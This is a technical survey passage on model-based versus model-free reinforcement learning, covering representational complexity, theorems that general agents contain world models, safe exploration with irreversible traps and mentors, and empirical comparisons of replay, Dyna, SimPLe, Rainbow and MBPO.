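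Feng and Zhong therefore looked for problems in which the best policy is complex too, and built them from logic problems such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets them all. No known method always does this quickly. 3-SAT becomes a control problem if an agent sets one variable at a time and receives a reward at the end when every condition holds. The rules are simple because a finished setting is easy to check. But an agent that always acted optimally would find a correct setting whenever one existed, so its policy must be as hard to compute as 3-SAT is to solve.

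A compact model does not remove this difficulty. Storing only the rules saves memory, but the agent then has to search for a good setting when it acts. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ settings to try. Clever search is often much faster than trying them all, but no known method is much faster in every case.

Feng and Zhong also prove that in a second family of problems, the model and the best policy are both simple while the values remain complex. From these results they propose a "potential" hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. The hierarchy has exceptions. For example, if an environment has complicated transitions and never gives a reward, the model is complex, but every policy is optimal and every value is zero.

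### A worked example in binary digits

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the whole part, which moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the effective horizon. The reward at each step is the first digit of the current state, minus a small penalty for action 1.

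When H = 4, γ is 0.75, action 1 adds 1/16, and its charge is about 0.21. From the state 0.6875, or 0.10110 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111, which has an extra 1 in the fourth place. That digit reaches the front four steps after the choice and then gives a reward of 1, which is worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, at the time of the choice. This is more than the charge, so action 1 is better.

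At 0.71875, or 0.10111 in binary, the shift already brings a 1 into the fourth place, so the agent should choose action 0. The best action always depends on the fifth digit, which changes every 1/32 along the line, so the optimal policy alternates between actions across 32 intervals. In general it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ intervals, or about two million for H = 20. The transition rules stay simple however large H is, because a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces for each action.

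The graph of a standard neural network with one input and one output is also made of straight pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows exponentially with H to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. However, the policy is complicated only for this kind of function. An agent that could read binary digits would only need to look at digit H + 1 and choose the opposite. A network with about H layers could also represent the values, but Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train even on a toy problem.

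Planning reduces what the agent has to store. If it looks *k* steps ahead with a correct model and uses stored values only for what comes after, it can act optimally with a value function of 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. With H = 20 and ten steps of planning, that is 2,048 pieces instead of two million. Trying every sequence of ten two-way choices takes 1,024 rollouts, so planning cuts memory by a factor of 1,024 and increases computation by about the same factor. The memory reduction applies only if the agent plans when it acts. An agent that uses its model to train a policy network still has to fit the complicated policy into that network.

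To check how common such problems are, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random ones with a horizon of ten and rules of at most four pieces. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of problems. On one problem whose best policy had 765 pieces, a model-free agent with 16,384 hidden units still fell short of the best possible reward after a million episodes, while planning three steps ahead with a learned model came close to it.

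The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Zhu and colleagues fitted networks to the transitions, rewards and optimal action values of simulated robots, and the errors for the action values were consistently larger. This is consistent with the theory, but a function can also be harder to fit for reasons other than its size. Dong and colleagues report finding no realistic environment where a large enough network could not represent the optimal values. On several simulated robot tasks, a model-free method with enough samples matched the best known performance. Adding planning reduced the number of samples it needed but did not improve the final result.

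### Simple actions in a complicated world

A model can also take more storage than a good policy. As Dong and colleagues point out, part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict and have no effect on the reward. Suppose a heating controller receives a temperature reading and a camera image of a busy street. A good policy is to heat the room whenever it is below 19 degrees, which requires storing one number. A model that predicted everything the controller observes would have to predict the traffic. The controller could model only the temperature, but it would first have to find out that the traffic doesn't matter.

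The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a broader case against models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *General agents contain world models*, he argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of perception and action without any explicit representation. A robot that can see a chair does not have to remember where the chair is, and what it sees is never out of date, as a stored map can be.

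But looking shows an agent only the present. To learn an action's effects from the world itself, the agent has to take the action and accept the consequences. This works well for steering around furniture but badly for deciding whether ice is thick enough to walk on. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against storing a detailed picture of the current state than against storing what actions do. Richens and colleagues write that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly.

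### A limited store of ready responses

Thane Ruthenis, in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, argues that an agent without a model will fail if its environment is varied enough. Such an agent can store only a limited number of responses, each with a description of the situation it suits. In a new situation, it uses the response with the closest description, or blends several. Ruthenis assumes that the more alike two situations are, the more likely an action that does well in one will do well in the other. So for any required level of performance, a stored response is good enough only within some maximum distance of the situation it suits. If most situations are farther than that from every stored one, the agent will usually fail. Training or evolution will then favour agents that work out what situation they are in and calculate a response.

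An agent can quickly run out of room to store responses as the number of features describing each situation grows. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no features, and a response still works if up to three of them change. Each stored response then covers 4,526 of the roughly one billion situations, so the agent needs at least 237,000 responses to cover them all. With 60 features and the same tolerance, it needs at least about 32 trillion.

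The argument depends on a measure of similarity, and Ruthenis admits to not knowing which one would work. Shuffling all the distant galaxies would be an enormous physical change, but it would barely affect what a newly created AI on Earth should do. Almost everything about the AI's situation would change if aliens replaced its human makers, though this is a small physical change by comparison. In the binary example, numbers only 1/32 apart require opposite actions. If situations counted as similar when the same action suits both, the agent would have to know which action suits each one before it could measure their similarity.

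Even if the premise holds, an agent can work without stored responses or a model. The heating controller's rule covers every possible street scene without predicting anything. Storing responses fails when there is no short rule for good actions, and a model then helps only if the environment has short rules. Otherwise the model won't fit in memory either.

In the formal version of the argument, Ruthenis also uses "world-model" to mean something that estimates the present state of the environment from the agent's observations, rather than something that predicts the next state. This is like diagnosing a patient's illness rather than predicting how the patient will respond to each drug. A further step turns the estimate into an action, and Ruthenis allows that this step might work like a calculator, without searching through possible futures.

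### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can do instead of how much it can store. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent always observes the state and can get from any state to any other.

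They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability *p*, and an observer wants to find *p*. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Step left, then press the button on ten separate visits to the room, with the door opening at most *k* times.
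- Step right, then do the same, with the door opening more than *k* times.

The observer can tell from the agent's first step which of the two it has chosen. If *p* is 0.3, the probability that the door opens at most twice in ten presses is 38%, and the probability that it opens at most three times is 65%. An ideal agent will therefore step right when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and left when *k* is 3 or more. The observer sees the choice change when *k* reaches 3 and estimates *p* at 3/10, or 0.3, without the agent ever having to press the button.

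An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it can settle for a 38% chance when 62% is available, because 38 is more than half of 62. The change could then come anywhere from *k* = 2 to *k* = 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. Asking about more presses narrows the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

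Here *n* is the depth of the goal. Fifty presses need a depth of 101, because the first step takes one sub-goal and each press takes two. With *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. Cutting it to a tenth takes goals about a hundred times as deep, although the error falls faster when δ is close to zero. The bound is also loose for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, goals of depth 101 allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without knowing much about rare transitions.

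Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and every one failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. With goals of depth 600, the errors were only slightly lower, at 0.155 and 0.031.

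The remaining error probably came from errors in what the agents had learned, not from the recovery method. In 10,000 steps, an agent visits each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 visits is typically off by about 0.03. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't show whether a model-free agent would acquire a model, because all the agents tested were model-based.

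A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no similar result holds for agents that pursue only goals to be met on the next step, even if they are optimal for every such goal. Suppose two buttons open a door equally often. Pressing either one is optimal whether they work 10% or 90% of the time, so an observer can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. If one button works better, the observer can infer only that the other is no better. These agents need to know which action is best, but they don't need a model.

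### Objections and limits

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must learn a model, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The conference version, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, had a slightly stronger title, *General agents need world models* (2025). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate agents' environments, cites the result as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models.

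Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to states that the agent cannot fully observe. The paper also shows that an observer can estimate *p* with much simpler questions. The observer can ask whether the agent would rather aim for the door to open on the next press or to stay shut for several presses in a row. If *p* = 0.3, the door stays shut for three presses with probability 0.34 and for four presses with probability 0.24. An ideal agent therefore prefers three shut presses to an opening on the next press, but prefers the opening to four shut presses. These two choices place *p* between 0.28 and 0.32.

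After its first step, the agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving mostly at random. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders will eventually reach the right room. Only the first choice takes skill, and it amounts to a bet on how often a transition will occur. This reading makes the theorem less surprising, because an agent that bets well on every transition must have information about the odds. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result also depends on the goals referring to the true state of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

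*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It proves that the failure rate of any suboptimal agent will exceed every fixed level below 100% if the depth of its goals has no limit. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than an ideal one to complete each sub-goal is 37% as likely to complete 100 of them in a row, and less than 1% as likely to complete 500. Richens and colleagues say that even an agent with a high failure rate must contain a very accurate model if the goals it can achieve are deep enough. But a real agent's failure rate rises with depth, so the bound on its model's error may stop improving. *World Models in Pieces* instead proposes testing the agent on a small set of goals and certifying only the transitions that those tests cover.

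Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorem also doesn't prove that the agent plans. In principle, an agent could store its response to every goal in a huge table. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table, but the agent would only be looking up answers. It would be model-free by OpenAI's test, which is whether an agent uses a function that predicts transitions.

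Such a table would be extremely large. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, while an environment with 20 states and five actions has only 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent that has to handle all those goals can use far less memory by storing the probabilities and computing its responses when it needs them. An agent with a single fixed goal doesn't save memory this way, because a table of its 100 action values takes up far less room than the model.

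The theorem also applies regardless of how an agent was trained, so it provides no evidence about which kind of training is more efficient. If a model-free method produces an agent that meets the requirement, that agent's policy contains the information in a model. The proof does not show whether training the agent to predict transitions directly would have taken fewer samples.

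## Mistakes that cannot be undone: arguments, proofs and tests

Counting samples assumes that an agent can always collect another one. But a robot that drives off a quay or an animal that eats the wrong mushroom collects no more. A long-standing argument holds that such errors give a learner its best reason to have a model:

1. An agent can enter some states but never leave them.
2. Pure trial and error reveals that an action is fatal only when the agent takes it.
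3. A model can predict the danger from other experience.
4. A learner that can die therefore gains from having a model.

The argument is usually traced to the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that thinking ahead "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, dates the remark to a 1977 lecture at Cambridge. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, built a classification of minds around it. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions in the world and repeats those that bring rewards. This works well, Dennett writes, "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". A Popperian creature first tests actions inside its head and discards the worst. In reinforcement learning terms, the Skinnerian creature is model-free and the Popperian creature plans with a model.

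The inner test is useful only if it draws on accurate information about the world. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett compares it to a flight simulator, where pilots learn to handle a crisis without risking their lives. A book describing the same crises would also help, though less. The information can come "either by inheritance or by acquisition", so the creature may not have to learn the model.

Inheritance also weakens the second premise, because an animal can inherit a warning without having a model. A rat that falls ill once after eating a food avoids that food afterwards. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) places this rat between the two kinds of creature, which he calls deliberate caricatures. The rat has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", and an experimenter can easily trick it because it relies so heavily on smell.

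Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, including any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter what it tries. By that definition, learning that a bell predicts food would be enough. For Godfrey-Smith, a true Popperian must work out an action's consequences before performing it. People can do this, and some other mammals and birds may be able to. He also treats imitation as a separate route beyond trial and error. Researchers have reported it in stingrays and tortoises. It lets an animal benefit from another's trials without predicting anything, but some animal still has to run those trials. He describes a model by Alan Rogers in which copying becomes less useful as copiers become common, because the environment changes and fewer animals are finding out what works now.

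### Traps and the assumption that hides them

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which the agent's losses grow in proportion to time, whatever it does next. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Before its first step, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so no algorithm can do well in both. A model doesn't help, because there is no data yet to estimate it from.

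Learning theorists commonly rule out traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, a condition called ergodicity or communication, depending on its exact form. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a related condition called recoverability and gives an example like Kosoy's to show that the general problem is not learnable without some such assumption. Another approach is to return the agent to the start after each episode. The sample counts of Chen and colleagues depend on similar assumptions, since their simulator lets the agent sample from any state and their exploring agents restart every H steps.

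These assumptions make reckless exploration look harmless. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter. Q-learning has the same problem, because its values are guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

A less obvious way to hide traps is to judge the agent only against what is still possible from its current state. An agent in a trap then counts as optimal, because nothing else it could do would be better.

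### Why exploring for ever is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard requires dangerous exploration. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches the best still possible from wherever it is. It must achieve this with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can have infinitely many states and never reset.

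The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses access to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that there are no longer recurring, recognisable situations from which some policy would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost much of its ability to act.

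The first part of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven into traffic seven times, survived, and never does so again. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the eighth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. A program could describe that environment, so the agent has to do well there too, which requires making the eighth attempt. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. The assumption that there is no heaven matters because an agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward would have little to gain from another attempt.

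The second part is a simple calculation. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue. A similar theorem covers agents that approach the best possible reward only on average over time, provided the dangerous opportunities keep arising often enough.

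The theorem doesn't establish how soon destruction will come, and it concerns agents that meet a very demanding standard, asymptotic optimality. One of the three people who proved it wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tried it, and so accepted the possibility of missing something wonderful, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't accept.

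The theorem also applies to agents that have a model. Cohen and colleagues discuss Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, three agents known to be asymptotically optimal. All three assign probabilities to possible environments and use them to plan, and all three end up destroyed or incapacitated. The danger comes from exploration, whether or not the agent has a model. A model protects a learner only if it contains knowledge of danger that came from a safe source, such as related experience, inheritance, a teacher or recorded data. This supports the third premise of the survival argument, but with a condition that the argument leaves out.

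### A Bayesian agent may stop

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, so it explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it loses by exploring. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, may therefore stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

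They give an example in which action 0 always pays 0.5, while action 1 pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to action 1 never paying and one quarter to it paying from the start. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 once at the start and continuing only if it pays is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If action 1 still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay has fallen to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent should stop.

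A failed try in this example loses the agent only one step's reward, but the same reasoning applies to fatal risks. Suppose an untried action will either kill the agent or raise its reward from 0.5 to 0.6 at every step from then on. The agent should try it if it puts the chance of death below one in six. At one in ten, its expected reward is 0.54, so it should go ahead, even though it will die one time in ten if its estimate is right, and perhaps much more often if the estimate is wrong. In Kosoy's pair of environments, an agent that thinks both equally likely has a 50% chance of falling into the trap on its first step, however well it plans. The Bayesian reply therefore shows that a planner need not die from exploring, but its safety depends on the beliefs it starts with.

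### Learning about danger from a teacher

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is Bayesian, and at each step it either does what looks best or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

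They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, while deferring to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The three competing algorithms also had models, but they explored on their own until they fell into traps.

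Kosoy had earlier proved a more precise result for environments with a finite number of states. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Such an action is safe because the advisor never enters traps. If the advisor also has some chance of taking the best action, the number of requests for help grows only with the fourth root of the effective horizon, so making the horizon 16 times as long roughly doubles the number of requests.

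*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are not catastrophic.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to agents that also seek reward and may never see the same state twice. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It acts alone only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough state, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Both its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking fall to zero over time.

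However, the rate can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps allows about 32,000 requests if one number describes the state, but about 530,000 if describing it takes ten numbers. The method also assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones, and that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar state.

This agent stores the mentor's choices and never predicts the next state, so it is model-free by OpenAI's test. It shows that a learner can survive without a model if it has a teacher and can generalise from the teacher's examples. The survival argument therefore shows that a mortal learner needs safe information about danger, but not that it must keep that information in a model.

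### Where a model is least reliable

An agent that stays safe collects little data about danger, so its model must extrapolate in the situations where an error could be fatal. Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that their agent, Mentee, explores safely. They warn that poor generalisation could still lead to its destruction when it acts on its own beliefs.

Rare accidents are a problem even with plenty of data. Suppose an agent has crossed a bridge 1,000 times without harm. A model based on counts estimates the chance of collapse as zero, but the record is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of 0.3% per crossing. At that rate, the agent would have a 95% chance of dying in the next 1,000 crossings. A model-free agent's stored value for crossing the bridge would be just as misleading.

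The usual precaution is pessimism, as it is for an agent that learns from a fixed record. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing model-based methods typically tighten their safety limits where the model is uncertain. For example, if a model predicts that a robot will stop in 0.8 metres, but could be wrong by 0.3, the robot should start braking at least 1.1 metres from a ledge. A robot this cautious may avoid places that are safe, and so never learn that they are. The paper proposes a method that explores deliberately only when its ordinary behaviour would not be informative enough.

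Pessimistic methods also need a safe starting point. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that safe model-based methods generally require a rough model, a set of states known to be safe and a backup controller, and guarantee safety only with high probability. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports instead that most model-based methods give strict guarantees, while model-free ones give probabilistic guarantees. The disagreement probably depends on how much of the model is learned from data. The review attributes the strict guarantees to prior information about the system's dynamics, whereas a model learned from samples always has some chance of being wrong.

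### Counting violations in experiments

The largest difference in recent tests comes from a car-racing task in which driving on grass counts as unsafe. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), four methods trained their policies entirely inside a learned simulator and so had no unsafe steps during that training. DrQ-v2, a model-free method that learned in the real environment, spent about 50,000 steps on grass before it reached the highest average return. The comparison favours the simulator because DrQ-v2 was learning to maximise return, not to avoid grass, and because the count for the other four methods excludes any unsafe steps taken while collecting data for the simulator. Still, if driving on grass had been fatal, DrQ-v2's training would have ended the first time it did so.

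Results are more mixed when both kinds of agent try to be safe. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares them on simulated navigation tasks. SafeDreamer, which is model-based, had very few safety violations but earned much less reward. On two harder tasks with four-legged robots, it stopped improving, while model-free methods learned successfully. PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method, did worse on both reward and safety with a cost limit of 2 than with a looser limit of 25.

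Model-free agents can also keep violations low during training. RL-SGF, the method in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), estimates reward and safety from trial episodes and uses those estimates to limit each change to the policy. Violations stayed below 0.4% with 10 episodes per estimate and were zero with 400. A common alternative, which adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour as it learns, produced significant violations. However, "safe" here means that a policy's estimated safety score is within a limit. Some runs began with unsafe policies and recovered, which would be impossible for an agent caught in a real trap.

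An agent that learns its safety limits as it explores may have to violate them to learn where they are. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns a barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. Violations became much rarer later in training, but that helps little if an early violation is fatal. Stricter safety requirements led to more violations during exploration and longer training.

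*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives the agent a safety policy before it starts to explore. During exploration, the agent made at most 27 mistakes on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart and at most seven on a drone task, and some runs had none. The number of mistakes varied with the initial safety policy. On the pole task, the agent reached fewer goals than an agent that ignored safety (about 70% compared with 98%), partly because some goals were close to failure.

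## Experiments setting learned models against replayed experience

An agent that keeps its past samples can keep learning from them without a model. A learned model therefore needs to outperform replay, not just an agent that uses each sample once. Replay and a learned model are similar enough that either can serve the same role in Sutton's Dyna method.

### Dyna and replay as one algorithm

Dyna repeats four steps:

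1. The agent takes a real action and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates its stored values from this sample, usually by Q-learning.
3. It updates its model, so that the model predicts this reward and next state better.
4. It picks a state and action from the past, gets a reward and next state from the model, and applies the update from step 2 to this simulated sample. It does this several times before acting again.

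In experience replay, the agent stores real samples and later learns from them again, instead of from samples simulated by a model. Long-Ji Lin analysed the technique in 1992. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (Neves, Batisteli and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Lin thought it wasteful to discard experiences that might be rare or, like those involving penalties, harmful to obtain. He also found that replay worked better than a model the agent had to learn for itself. DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games from the screen, later made replay standard in agents with neural networks. Drawing samples at random also helped DQN's network because successive frames of a game are so alike.

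Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that, other things being equal, a learned model should not beat replay if the agent queries it only at states and actions it has already tried. Even if the model reproduced every transition in the agent's memory perfectly, each simulated sample would be a copy of a real one, so the updates would be the same as in replay. A less accurate model would get some transitions wrong.

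Replay also usually takes less computation than a learned model, because it reads samples from memory instead of generating them with a network. But its memory use grows with the amount of experience stored. A million greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels take up about seven gigabytes, whereas a network stays the same size however much data it learns from.

### What a model can add

Replayed experience includes only the outcomes of actions the agent took. A learned model can also predict the outcomes of other actions, or what will happen from a state the agent has never visited. This lets the agent plan from its present state, which in a rich environment will rarely match anything in memory.

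Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that an agent can tolerate some model error when it uses the model to plan its next actions. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent will go there, find a wall and collect the sample that corrects the mistake. If the agent instead uses simulated samples to update its values, the imaginary shortcut raises the stored value of a real state.

A model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action probably came before a given state. The agent then updates the predicted earlier state. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may update a state that doesn't exist, which does less harm than wrongly updating a real one.

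In one small grid world, a maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook, one agent replayed real samples and another used a neural network as a model to simulate one step forward from remembered states. More updates per real step helped both agents about equally, so the model brought no clear advantage.

In a second grid, with four connected rooms, an agent learned a tabular model and searched ahead from its current state before each move. With deeper search, it needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the same grid to compare replay with forward and backward simulation. Backward simulation learned faster than forward simulation and matched replay early on, but ended slightly behind it. Forward simulation took about 2,000 episodes to catch up with replay. When each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square, forward simulation never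 reached the best policy. The researchers suspected that this was because their model sampled the next state and the reward independently, and so could pair them inconsistently.

Simulated samples can also make learning unstable, even when the model is exactly right. In one example with two states, no rewards and γ = 0.99, the agent stores a single number *w* and estimates the states' values as *w* and 2*w*, so the correct *w* is zero. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2. If *w* starts above zero, an update at state 1 raises it on average, because the next state has a higher estimated value on average, while an update at state 2 lowers it. Updating the two states equally often brings *w* to zero, but if state 1 receives more than about 68% of the updates, *w* grows without limit. This happens because the states the agent updates don't match the states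 the model leads to. Replaying whole episodes, with every sample equally likely, avoids the mismatch, and van Hasselt and colleagues prove that it is stable when values are a linear function of the state's features. Replay that favours some samples loses this guarantee.

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

The larger test used 26 Atari video games. In 2019, the program SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning) learned each game from 102,400 real steps, about two hours of play. It trained a neural network to predict the game's next frames and rewards, then trained its policy only on simulated play, about 15.2 million samples. SimPLe's developers compared it with Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent with replay, and found that SimPLe needed far less real experience.

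Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million real steps, so Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted it to 100,000. Their version updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, began replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used the rewards from 20 successive steps in each update instead of three. They also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. Their version replayed 3.2 million samples, about a fifth of the number SimPLe had simulated, and each replayed sample took less computation to produce than a simulated one.

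The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% above it after 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues count 17 games in which Rainbow did better, although their table of scores shows 16. Results varied widely between games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a person scores 100%, Rainbow scored about 100% on James Bond and SimPLe 35%, but on Pong Rainbow scored 4% and SimPLe 73%.

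Updating more often mattered most. Rainbow's performance fell more when it went back to updating every fourth step than when it used fewer rewards per update. Replaying the same total number of samples in larger, less frequent batches did not make up the difference.

SimPLe's developers replied in the final version of their paper that the comparison had used scores from their first preprint, which they had since improved. With the new scores, SimPLe and Rainbow were each ahead in 13 of the 26 games. Rainbow still used less computation, and SimPLe still lacked the large advantage in learning from limited experience that had made it notable.

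### How small errors grow

A model that predicts one step accurately can still be useless over hundreds of steps, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step rollout has a 61% chance of being right throughout, and a 500-step rollout less than 1%. One bad prediction may also lead to a state unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, shows a simulated hopping robot gradually losing its regular motion over a 450-step rollout.

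A standard bound limits how much this can matter. Let ε be the one-step model error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any outcome, averaged over the states the agent visits. Let *r* be the largest possible reward. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove that a policy's real return can fall below the return predicted by the model by at most

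2γrε / (1−γ)²

provided the policy is the one that collected the data. The square appears because an error can occur at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and each can spoil the rewards of about as many later steps. With γ = 0.9, *r* = 1 and a model error of 1%, the bound is 1.8, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 198, which promises nothing because the maximum return is 100. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1, the model error would have to be about one in 20,000.

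The bound is pessimistic, but large losses are possible. In the two-state environment used to derive the lower limit on samples, a model that omitted a 1% chance of falling into the unrewarded state would give the rewarded state a value of 100 when γ is 0.99, although its true value is about 50.

Optimising a policy makes such errors more harmful because it favours plans that the model overrates. If 100 plans are all truly worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 12.5. With 10,000 plans, it will appear to be worth nearly 13.9, so a more thorough search widens the gap between estimated and true value. Learning a policy exploits the model's errors in the same way, but gradually. If a model wrongly predicts that a robot can run faster while leaning far forward, each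 policy update will make the robot lean a little more, towards postures for which the model has little data. The error will remain until the robot tries the posture in the real world and falls.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues developed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which keeps its simulated rollouts short so that model errors don't grow much. After each real step, MBPO picks many states from its record of real experience and simulates a few steps from each, using the current policy to choose actions. It then trains the policy on these simulated steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method. Because rollouts can start from any recorded state, even one-step rollouts can cover the end of a 1,000-step task.

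These rollouts are not equivalent to replay because, although they start from states in the agent's memory, the current policy may choose actions the agent never took there. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that the simulated data reflect the agent's present behaviour better than its old samples do. Its method adapts each rollout to where the model seems reliable, rather than using a fixed rollout length.

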